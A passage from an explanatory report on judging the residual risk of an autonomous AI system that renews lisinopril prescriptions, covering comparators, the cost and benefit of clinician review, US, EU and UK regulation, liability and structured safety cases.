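The choice of comparator matters more than any other part of the criterion. The table compares the AI system acting alone, at 0.6 serious injuries a year, with four alternatives. The second and fourth rows use new invented figures. Best achievable care adds a pharmacist who can see blood results and stops half of the wrong renewals instead of a quarter. The figure for no care assumes the tablets prevent a stroke or heart attack in 10 of the clinic's 5,000 patients each year.

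| Comparator | Serious injuries a year | Verdict on the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| Current care: a clinician alone | 0.96 | Safer |
| Best achievable care: AI, an approving clinician and a better-informed pharmacist | 0.2 | Three times as risky |
| AI with human review | 0.3 | Twice as risky |
| No care: nobody renews the tablets | 10 | Far safer |

The argument for comparing the AI system with current care is that patients now receive that care, and that rejecting an improvement because something better is conceivable leaves them worse off. Both premises are true. But the clinic could introduce the AI system with human review as soon as it could introduce the system alone, so the argument supports buying the system but not removing the review.

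Comparing the AI acting alone with the same AI under human review isolates the effect of the review. The usual objection is that this comparison overstates how many errors reviewers catch. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 31 of 140 studies raised concerns about patient safety, including automation bias. This is a reason to measure review as clinicians actually perform it. If they catch only 10% of the system's misses, injuries with review rise from 0.3 to 0.54 a year, and the two options are almost equally safe.

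The company and the clinic can be accountable for decisions that no clinician saw, because accountability can rest with whoever controls the decision. Some writers would still keep clinician review regardless of the measured risk. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) defends it as an ethical commitment, on the premise that the clinician should hold both the authority to decide and the accountability for the decision. But a clinician who approves thirty renewals an hour from an incomplete record has little real control over them. The prescribers whom LaRocco and colleagues surveyed assigned more responsibility for harm to organisations than to individuals, and accepted more of it themselves when the system had escalated the case to them.

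*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, sets a narrower requirement that is easier to defend. A patient or clinician must be able to request human review before the AI system's decision takes effect. The lisinopril system sends its prescription within a minute, so it would meet this requirement only if the app let patients choose a clinician before they submit the request, which would be a small change.

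It is right to compare an AI system with no care when its patients would otherwise get none, as with people with diabetes who never have an eye examination. But a health service has to show that this is true for each group of patients, and it is false for the lisinopril clinic, whose patients already have clinicians. A system that a health service accepts because of a shortage may also outlast the shortage, or reduce the pressure to end it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* rejects the idea that human override is a luxury for well-resourced health systems.

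Best achievable care is a better target for the next version of the system than a condition for the first. The argument for using it as the comparator is that patients deserve it, and BSI does expect manufacturers to consider the alternatives to their device, including no intervention. But the state of the art need not be the most advanced option, and HSE similarly denies that a high standard becomes compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. The clinic's present service would also fail by this comparator.

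A team that wants to remove human verification should therefore compare its system with AI plus human review wherever the clinic could staff that review. The system should also do no worse than current care for any patient group.

### What two minutes per request would buy

If a clinician spends two minutes on each of the 20,000 requests, the review takes about 670 hours a year and averts 0.3 serious injuries. Averting one injury therefore takes about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. But clinicians already see the 6,000 requests that the system escalates, so the extra review covers only the 14,000 renewals. That takes about 470 hours a year, or about 1,600 hours per serious injury averted.

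Neither figure justifies dropping the review under ALARP, which requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values a prevented death at £1,336,800, a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200, a serious injury at £20,500 and a slight one at £300, in 2003 prices. With the severities estimated earlier for the lisinopril system, the review prevents about £54,400 worth of harm a year, with 0.03 prevented deaths accounting for three quarters of that value. If a clinician's hour costs £60, the full 670 hours cost about £40,000, which is less than the value of the harm prevented.

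The verdict depends on how many errors the clinician catches, and on whether the system should handle some patients at all. In the example, patients whose care is spread over several hospitals account for half of the 20 wrong renewals. Suppose they make 2,000 of the requests. A clinician who decided those 2,000 without seeing the system's answer, and missed the usual 8% of unsafe ones, would take 67 hours and prevent 0.2 serious injuries. The last two rows of the table below show what reviewing the other 18,000 would then add.

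| Review | Serious injuries averted a year | Hours per injury averted | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests; clinician catches 50% of misses | 0.3 | 2,200 | 0.7 |
| All requests; clinician catches 10% | 0.06 | 11,000 | 3.7 |
| The other 18,000; clinician catches 50% | 0.15 | 4,000 | 1.3 |
| The other 18,000; clinician catches 10% | 0.03 | 20,000 | 6.6 |

HSE expects employers to adopt a measure when the ratio is 1 or less, and possibly when it is 2 or less, so the clinic would have to keep the review in the first and third rows. The clinic could argue for removing it in the second and fourth. But HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a ratio of 3.7 is a weak basis for removing a safeguard. Using current prices for injuries would lower all four ratios and strengthen the case for keeping the review.

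A team also needs a stronger justification for removing an existing check than for declining to add a new one. The Office of Rail and Road, which regulates Britain's railways, usually accepts the removal of a control only if circumstances or the understanding of the hazard have changed, or if keeping it is clearly grossly disproportionate (ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025)). HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis override good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. Measuring that a review catches 10% of errors would count as a change in understanding. The clinic should then try to repair the review, for example by planting test errors, and drop it only if that fails.

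The case for dropping the review is stronger if clinicians spend the saved hours on something more useful. In 670 hours, they could spend 20 minutes with each of about 2,000 patients whose blood tests are overdue. These appointments would prevent more harm than the review if they averted at least one serious injury per 6,700 patients. The argument holds only if the clinic puts the appointments in its plan and keeps them there. If it cuts the hours to reduce its budget instead, patients lose a safeguard and get nothing in return.

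Under the European rule, most of this arithmetic is irrelevant, because the review halves the risk and its cost is no reason to leave it out. To omit the review, the manufacturer would have to show that it does too little to count as a real control, or that it harms patients enough to worsen the ratio of benefit to risk. The obvious source of such harm is delay. Suppose, as before, that one in every 600 cases of a patient running out of tablets leads to a stroke or heart attack. If patients ran out while waiting for approval in 1% of the 14,000 renewals, the review would cause 0.23 serious injuries and avert 0.3. Above 1.3%, it would cause more serious injuries than it averted.

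Even then, the manufacturer would have to explain why a faster review could not prevent the delay. A same-day review might cost more, but the rule does not allow cost as a justification.

### Holding benefits to the same standard

The delay argument depends heavily on the one in 600 figure, which is invented and probably too high for a gap of a few days. If the figure were one in 6,000, the review would do net harm only if patients ran out of medication in more than about 13% of the 14,000 renewals. A team that needs three tables to defend its miss rate should also have evidence for the benefits before letting them decide whether the risk is acceptable.

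The team can estimate benefits in steps, as it does harms. It needs the number of patients who now run out of tablets, the share of those gaps that the system prevents, and the injuries those prevented gaps would have caused. Pharmacy records can supply the first two if the team compares gaps between collections before and after launch with those at a similar clinic that did not adopt the system. The number of renewals issued within a minute does not measure gaps, since many of those patients had two weeks of tablets left.

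The team also has to show that the benefit comes from removing the human check. A reminder two weeks before the tablets run out might prevent most of the gaps while a clinician still approves every request. Only the gaps that remain after such simple measures count in favour of autonomous action.

Van Vroonhoven quotes ISO 14971's definition of benefit, which covers effects on an individual's health, on patient management and on public health. Shorter queues can therefore count as a benefit, but saving clinicians' time counts only to the extent that it helps patients. Claims of better access also need checking, because the people who gain most from an app are likely to have tidy records and a recent blood test, and most of them could get a renewal anyway. In the German eye study, the patients the software could not grade were older and more often had severe disease. The lisinopril team should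 count how many people get treatment on time who did not before, and report how many of them belong to groups the clinic had been failing.

### Objections that an average cannot answer

**Some patients may be worse off.** On average, the lisinopril system is safer than a clinician alone. But for the one patient in ten who has care at several hospitals, it causes 15 serious injuries per 100,000 requests, about triple the 4.8 with a clinician who misses the same 8% in every group. For everyone else, the system causes 1.7. HSE judges individual risk by the people most exposed, and applying that principle here means sending these patients' requests to a clinician.

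**Patients may mind machine errors more.** In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women were much more tolerant of a cancer missed by a radiologist than of one missed by an AI system, because they saw human error as understandable. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a similar pattern outside medicine, in a German survey of 3,086 people about uses such as credit scoring. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* had patients with this disease, which damages central vision, rank whole packages of care. They cared most about the error rate and about having the result checked, and little about whether a human or an AI system made the decision or whether the checker was human.

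An injury is just as bad whether a person or a machine caused it, so dislike of machines alone is a weak reason to prefer a more dangerous service. Patients have a better reason to prefer one when the AI makes errors that no competent person would make, such as accepting a potassium of 0.58. Patients cannot anticipate these errors, and a person glancing at the result would have prevented them. The team should count them separately and remove them even if the total risk is already acceptable.

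**One fault can harm many people at once.** Two of the Swedish women made this point by contrasting a systematic fault in an AI system with a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day. A yearly average hides such a cluster of injuries, which could overwhelm the clinic and destroy patients' trust. HSE assesses this kind of risk separately from the risk to each individual. The lisinopril team could set a second criterion limiting how many patients a fault may reach before someone notices. If the clinic tries each new version on 5% of requests for two weeks, a faulty update affects about 40 requests instead of 770.

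**Consent does not reduce risk.** A patient who ticks a box is as likely to develop a dangerous heart rhythm as before. ISO 14971 distinguishes disclosing residual risks, which helps people choose, from giving safety information, such as when to stop the tablets, which can reduce risk. Consent also has moral force only if the patient can realistically refuse. If the app replies in a minute but the clinician takes two weeks, a patient with three tablets left has little choice.

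**The people who benefit from the system may not be the ones who bear its risk.** The clinic saves money, patients with simple records save time, and patients with complicated records suffer half of the injuries. When a safety measure transfers risk to other people, HSE requires that the added risk count against the measure's benefits. A table of gains and losses for each group would show such a transfer. If one group only loses, the team should change the system for that group before considering the total across all groups.

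### Bad justifications

| Justification | Flaw |
|---|---|
| "No incidents reported" | People seldom report incidents, and at 0.6 serious injuries a year there is a 55% chance of none in the first year anyway |
| "It is 99% accurate" | An error rate of 1% means 200 wrong decisions in 20,000 requests, which could be half of all the unsafe ones |
| "Humans make mistakes too" | They do, but the team still has to measure how many on the same cases, and how many remain when a human and the AI system work together |
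| "We cannot afford reviewers" | ORR treats what an organisation can afford as irrelevant; under ALARP, only cost relative to the risk removed counts, and under the European rule cost does not count |
| "A doctor remains responsible" | This settles who answers for an injury and does nothing to prevent it |
| "Another hospital already uses it" | That hospital may have better records, different patients or twice as many escalations |
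| "The next version will be better" | Patients are exposed to this version |

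## What regulators require and who is responsible

A clinic can meet its own acceptance criterion and still break the law. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom decide who must assess residual risk, what evidence the assessment needs and who is responsible for it, but they have not set a number for acceptable risk. None of the three generally bans medical AI that acts without a human check, although US prescription law comes close to banning the lisinopril system.

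### When US law treats the software as a device

The FDA regulates medical devices, and in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the exemption. The guidance does not bind anyone, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

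1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An autonomous clinical action fails the last two criteria, because no professional receives a recommendation. Software that reports X-rays also fails the first, as does software that doses insulin, because the FDA counts repeated glucose sensor readings as a pattern. The lisinopril system meets the first two, and the guidance gives a potassium result in a health record as an example of medical information.

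Software that loses the exemption is a device only if its maker also intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Renewing blood-pressure tablets seems to fit that description, but the FDA has not said so directly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the January revision does not address AI-generated prescription renewals. The team should ask the FDA before launch and keep the answer in its risk file.

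The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to add a clinician's signature. If a clinician approved every renewal and could see the reasons for it, the same software might escape device regulation. The FDA used to object to software that offered only one recommendation, but it now tolerates this if only one option is clinically appropriate. The fourth criterion limits the loophole. Under it, the guidance recommends that the software include a description of its testing and flag missing or unexpected data, and it excludes time-critical decisions from the exemption because the clinician would have no time to check.

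Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics article from 2004. The citation is weak, but the concern is sound, since clinicians in some recent experiments accepted half or more of an AI system's wrong recommendations. A better criticism is that a supplier could follow the FDA's recommendations, which cover what the clinician can see, without measuring how many errors clinicians catch.

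### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or other open-ended output). ISO's new specification on machine learning excludes these devices. The paper creates no duties yet and states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. It leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

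The paper places each function of a device on a grid with two axes, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes. The first axis has four positions: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. For example, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. A language-model system that renews lisinopril prescriptions would be at the autonomous end of the first axis and fairly high on the second because a wrong renewal can kill.

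Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid's axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The match is loose, because two autonomous renewal systems occupy the same position on the grid even if one misses 1% of unsafe requests and the other 20%. A team can use the grid to decide how much evidence to collect, but must estimate the size of the risk from the evidence itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) accepts the grid as a guide to how much evidence is needed, including for assessing residual risk, but opposes using it to determine a device's legal class. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design around the categories instead of reducing the risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)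 notes that the FDA's paper does not specify the evidence for each part of the grid.

The FDA is considering a test of competency modelled on the training of doctors. Makers would first run benchmarks on the finished device, not on the language model alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements of these benchmarks. Several would suit the lisinopril system: recognising when to escalate, avoiding false confidence, spotting implausible values, giving the same answer when the input is reworded, and pausing for a human before an irreversible action. Makers would then confirm the results with one or more of five methods:

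- tests on past patients' data
- silent trials, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
- conversations with actors who play patients
- clinicians' judgements of real cases
- prospective studies, including randomised trials

The choice of comparator may matter more than the method. For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the system with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The lisinopril system misses 5% of unsafe requests, so it would pass against a median clinician who misses 8%, even though it causes twice as many injuries alone as it does when a clinician approves its actions. Lenz adds that the paper does not explain how makers should derive their acceptance criteria.

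The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, strongly favours this because a pre-launch study tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics is right that some failures appear only in use, but monitoring finds them only if someone looks, and the lisinopril system's injuries and wrong renewals are too rare to show up quickly. Patients would bear the extra risk in the meantime. Accepting more uncertainty is easier to defend for insulin, where a sensor reveals a bad dose within hours. Lenz doubts that the FDA will adopt the idea, because the agency has been reluctant to make similar exchanges that its own guidance already allows.

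According to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a pilot allows Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind to offer products to patients without the usual marketing authorisation if they send the FDA data on how the products perform. Critics object that the companies largely define their own safety limits. Joining the pilot would let a team launch sooner, but being allowed to collect evidence does not show that the residual risk is acceptable.

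Sources disagree about whether the FDA has cleared any generative AI device. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way, while Innolitics cites the December 2025 clearance of a product called UpDoc. Innolitics describes a system in which a language model talks to the patient and a fixed protocol determines the treatment, under a clinician's supervision. The clearance would therefore be a poor precedent for a language model that decides treatment on its own.

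### Who may prescribe in the United States

Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", and the states issue those licences, so FDA clearance would not make the lisinopril system a prescriber. A clinic therefore needs either a licensed person in whose name the software issues renewals, where the rules allow it, or special permission from the state, as Utah granted.

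In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed a third route in the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system count as a practitioner if the state concerned authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and has not come to a vote. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

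Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model state law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI with no human supervision of individual cases. A new company would get a provisional licence for two years, and would keep its licence if it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the law failed in Idaho and Iowa this year. The performance standard is reasonable, but the automatic licence undermines it, because patients could face the risk before anyone outside the company had examined the evidence.

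The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). Its October 2026 framework for AI agents would have them earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026, *AMA*). These positions are compatible because a state could let a tested system renew lisinopril prescriptions without giving it a doctor's general licence.

State medical boards license and discipline physicians. In 2024 their national federation, the FSMB, advised that physicians be held accountable for the outcomes of the AI they use, and that AI only supplement their judgement (Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI*, 2024). That advice does not fit a prescription that AI renews without a physician's review. In May 2026 the federation set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, partly in response to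 state programmes that relax the rules for AI (FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Landi's *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (2026) reports that the federation now wants tighter oversight and physician-level standards for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions. The recommendations take effect only where a state adopts them, so a company working in several states may face several sets of rules.

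The split between federal and state powers is in dispute. The FDA regulates products and the states regulate the practice of medicine, but software that prescribes is a product that also practices medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers question how far the FDA's authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's work. Until a court or Congress settles this, a team should plan to satisfy both the FDA and state regulators.

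### European Union: two laws on the same residual risk

The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of autonomous systems, like those of other devices, to reduce risks and weigh the remaining risks against the benefit. They must also tell users about the remaining risks, which for an autonomous action means informing both the clinic and the patient.

The regulation also requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to examine the maker's evidence for any device in class IIa or above. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong lisinopril renewal can stop the heart, so on a strict reading the system belongs in class III, alongside the DERM skin cancer software. After launch, the maker must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within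 10 if a patient has died.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that a notified body must assess. Under Article 9, the maker must judge both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The maker must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A team that chose its acceptance criterion after seeing the results would therefore breach the Act as well as good practice. The maker can include this work in its existing risk file, because the Act defines risk much as ISO 14971 does.

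Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require anyone to approve each decision. It scales the oversight to the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if autonomous action were illegal. The legislators could have required a human check of every case for all high-risk systems, but did so only for certain systems that identify people from physical features such as their faces, where two people must confirm each match.

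The opposing argument relies on the power to override the output "in any particular situation". Nobody can override a prescription that the system sends within a minute, although the clinic can still cancel it until the patient collects the tablets. No court has ruled on the point. A cautious team would build in the short delay, the means of cancelling and the stop switch described earlier, and give a named person the time and authority to use them.

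These two articles do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 2 August 2028. The Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to amend the device rules would stop these articles from applying directly to devices and leave equivalent duties to later legislation under the device rules. Makers should check the consolidated text before setting a timetable, but they would gain little by waiting, since the Medical Device Regulation already requires most of the same risk work.

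Data protection law applies now and may be the bigger obstacle. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Renewing heart medication probably has a similarly significant effect. When such a decision uses health data, the clinic needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. In practice, these include a way to reach a human and contest the decision. Consent must also be freely given, so the patient needs a realistic alternative to the app.

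In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. By the same reasoning, a clinician's habitual approval of every renewal might not count as human involvement, and Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

### United Kingdom: two safety cases and a named clinician

England has the most explicit rules on who assesses the risk of health software. DCB0129 applies to makers and DCB0160 to the health organisations that deploy their products. Each standard requires a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management.

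The clinic cannot rely on the maker's assessment alone. The maker can test whether the lisinopril system applies its exclusions, but only the clinic knows how often hospital letters go unfiled or how many clinicians are on leave in August. The risk that a patient runs out of tablets while waiting for an answer (H4 in the hazard log) is mainly the clinic's. Neither standard contains special requirements for software that acts alone. The current editions date from 2018, and NHS England has been reviewing both, so a team should confirm which edition its contract requires.

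In Great Britain, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, applies separate rules that still derive from older European law. These rules put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, which lets the maker certify its own product. The lisinopril system could therefore need review by a notified body in Ireland but no outside review in Great Britain. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers test how to produce evidence for products that fit the present rules badly. Makers who take part must still meet all their legal duties. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

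The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made British data law looser than the EU's for most automated decisions. But it kept strict limits on decisions that use health data without meaningful human involvement, so a clinic still needs a legal basis, such as explicit consent, and a way for patients to reach a human.

### Who signs for the residual risk

Several people sign, and each signature covers something different. The table applies the European and English rules to the lisinopril system.

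| Who signs | What the signature covers | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The residual risk is acceptable for the stated patients, inputs and version | Whether this clinic's records and staff match those assumptions |
| The maker's clinical safety officer | The maker's hazard log and safety case are sound | The commercial decision to sell |
| The clinic's clinical safety officer | The local hazards and controls are sound | Money and staff for the controls |
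| The clinic's senior management | The clinic may switch the system on, and will pay for the controls | Errors in the software that the maker concealed or missed |
| The clinician who answers escalated requests | Each decision that the clinician makes | Renewals that the system issued alone |

A notified body certifies that the maker has met the requirements, but the maker remains responsible for the product. The clinical safety officer is an adviser with the authority to object, and should not be made to take the blame. An officer who can approve the system but cannot stop it or hire another clinician has no control over the risk. Senior management has that control, so it should be named as responsible for the overall residual risk.

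US federal law does not require an equivalent of the clinical safety officer. A US clinic can appoint one anyway, and should at least record who accepted the risk on its behalf. Otherwise the maker can point to its instructions, the clinic can point to the FDA's clearance, and the doctors can point to the clinic, and no one will have judged the risk to the clinic's own patients.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

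The answer depends on what went wrong. Suppose four patients suffer the same dangerous heart rhythm after a renewal:

| Cause | Who would probably have to pay |
|---|---|
| A faulty update disabled the potassium rule | The maker |
| The clinic left a hospital letter unread for a month | The clinic |
| The system escalated the request, and a clinician approved it without looking | The clinician or their employer |
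| The patient's kidneys failed two months after a normal test, and every control worked as designed | Possibly nobody |

The last patient suffered a harm that the hazard log lists as a residual risk. Under most malpractice law, patients receive compensation only if their care fell below a reasonable standard, and a careful clinician with the same record might also have renewed the tablets. Accepting a residual risk can therefore mean accepting that some injured patients will receive no compensation.

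Strict product liability, which does not require the patient to prove carelessness, closes part of this gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that makers put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Liability still requires a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A maker could reply that it had disclosed the risk and that no system can detect kidney failure if nobody has tested for it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims over AI, so national law governs those claims.

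In Britain, NHS trusts have state-backed cover for clinical negligence, so most injured patients have a defendant that can pay. This cover does not determine whether the trust can recover the money from the AI system's maker, and courts have yet to establish how far the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software.

US law is less settled still, and much of it depends on there being a doctor between the product and the patient. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. An autonomous system may involve no such doctor, so its maker might have to warn each patient directly. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims over a device's safety, while *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left most such claims open for devices cleared through the lighter route.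 A patient's chance of compensation could thus depend on which route the maker chose years earlier. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but this was an early ruling and offers little guidance on medical devices.

Several groups want the makers of autonomous systems to be liable for them. The AMA has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for misdiagnosis and system failure, and insure against it. In comments to the FDA, provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative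 AI medical devices*). The Cicero Institute's model law would create a provider–patient relationship between the company and a patient who relies on its service, which is the usual starting point for a malpractice claim. The maker of the diabetic eye software LumineticsCore already accepts liability for its system's errors.

The best argument for this is that it gives the maker a continuing reason to reduce the risk. Suppose a serious injury costs $500,000 on average and the maker pays for every such injury that a wrong renewal causes. At 0.6 injuries a year, the expected cost is $300,000, or $15 for each of the 20,000 requests. Halving the miss rate would save the maker $150,000 a year. If only one in five injured patients claimed, the saving would fall to $30,000.

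Many of the lisinopril system's wrong renewals begin with errors in the clinic's records, which the maker does not control. A maker that had to pay for all the resulting injuries might escalate far more requests and overwhelm the clinicians, or refuse to sell to clinics with poor records. A fairer contract would make the maker liable for every decision within the limits on the description form, and the clinic liable for unfiled letters, unanswered escalations and any use outside those limits. This works only if the maker has enough insurance or reserves to pay. EU device law requires makers to have financial cover in proportion to the risk, the type of device and the size of the company, but a small company's cover may not be enough if a faulty update injures many people at once.

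The clinic should also ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a decision that no clinician made. Malpractice policies usually cover professional services provided by people, so the clinic's insurer could argue that an unreviewed renewal was a product failure, while the AI maker's insurer could argue that it was medical care.

Contracts can undo any allocation of liability. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that some AI vendors reserve broad contractual protections for themselves, and that patients face substantial barriers to getting the records that would show what happened. A clinic should refuse a clause that makes it pay for the vendor's errors. It should also record the inputs, software version and reason for every renewal, and give these records to an injured patient on request, because patients can do little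 with a right to compensation if they cannot find out which system made the decision.

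## Writing the justification and keeping it valid

Anyone who signs for a residual risk, or wants to dispute it, needs to see how the team arrived at it. A safety case sets this out as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, eight years after the reactor fire at Windscale. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own.

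*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this approach with compliance, where people assume a product is safe because its makers followed certain technical standards. The lisinopril team cannot rely on compliance alone, because no standard specifies how many wrong renewals are too many.

### From a claim down to the evidence

A safety case starts with one claim about the whole system. The team splits that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test result or an audit to support it. They write its assumptions and any remaining doubts beside each claim.

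Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws the argument as a diagram, with a different shape for each kind of element and arrows between them. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* uses it for an emergency department. Part of the diagram for the lisinopril system would contain these elements:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Rectangle | The residual risk of automatic renewal at this clinic is acceptable |
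| Context | Rounded rectangle | The current description form and software version 1.0 |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each row of the hazard log, then over the total |
| Smaller claim | Rectangle | The software renews only if a kidney test from the past six months is normal |
| Evidence | Circle | Results for blood samples dated one day either side of the limit |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Laboratory results reach the record within a day |
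| Claim without support so far | Rectangle with a diamond | The clinic can stop a faulty update before it affects 50 patients |

The diamond shows the team where work remains, and the arrows help the team trace the effects of later changes. For example, if the laboratory begins to send its results weekly instead of daily, the team can follow the arrows to find which claims relied on daily delivery.

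The diagram should also show doubts. Habli and colleagues attach a small black square to any link that needs a separate argument about confidence, such as the link to the list of hazards. For lisinopril, that argument would explain who looked for hazards, which methods they used and what they overlooked in an earlier version. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* warns that gaps in knowledge weaken confidence in a claim, so the team should record these gaps even if it can't fill them.

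According to *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, GSN suits people who start from a claim and work down, while another notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, starts from the evidence and works up to the claims it can support. A team that has built its case from the top down should also check which claims its evidence can support. For example, a test on 500 unsafe requests supports a claim about the miss rate, but not one about how many patients come to harm.

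### AMLAS, and what it leaves out

AMLAS, the University of York method that researchers applied to the sepsis software, builds a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a GSN template for each. The lisinopril team would use the stages as follows:

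1. **Scope.** Decide what the model has to contribute to safety. Here, it must catch unsafe requests that the fixed exclusions let through.
2. **Requirements.** Turn that into something measurable, such as catching at least 80% of those requests.
3. **Data.** Show that the past renewals used for training and testing are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Record how the developers built the model and why they made each choice.
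5. **Verification.** Have people outside the development team test the model on cases that its developers have not used.
6. **Deployment.** Repeat the tests on the clinic's own computers, and log every assumption about how the clinic will use the model.

The stages link a clinical danger to a line of code. In the sepsis study, Festor and colleagues started from the danger of giving a maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure and ended with a 30-point penalty for that choice during training.

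The full process is a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS case for a car's emergency brake, for which the process produced 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. A clinic could not produce such evidence, but it can ask the supplier for it.

AMLAS also takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given. If the clinic never thought of patients whose hospital stopped their lisinopril, the model can pass all six stages and still endanger them. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* therefore tells manufacturers to bring in clinicians before the first stage. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that the method is mainly for traditional machine learning, not generative AI. A team whose system uses a language model can keep the structure but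 has to find its own evidence on hazards such as invented facts.

### Published safety cases for clinical AI

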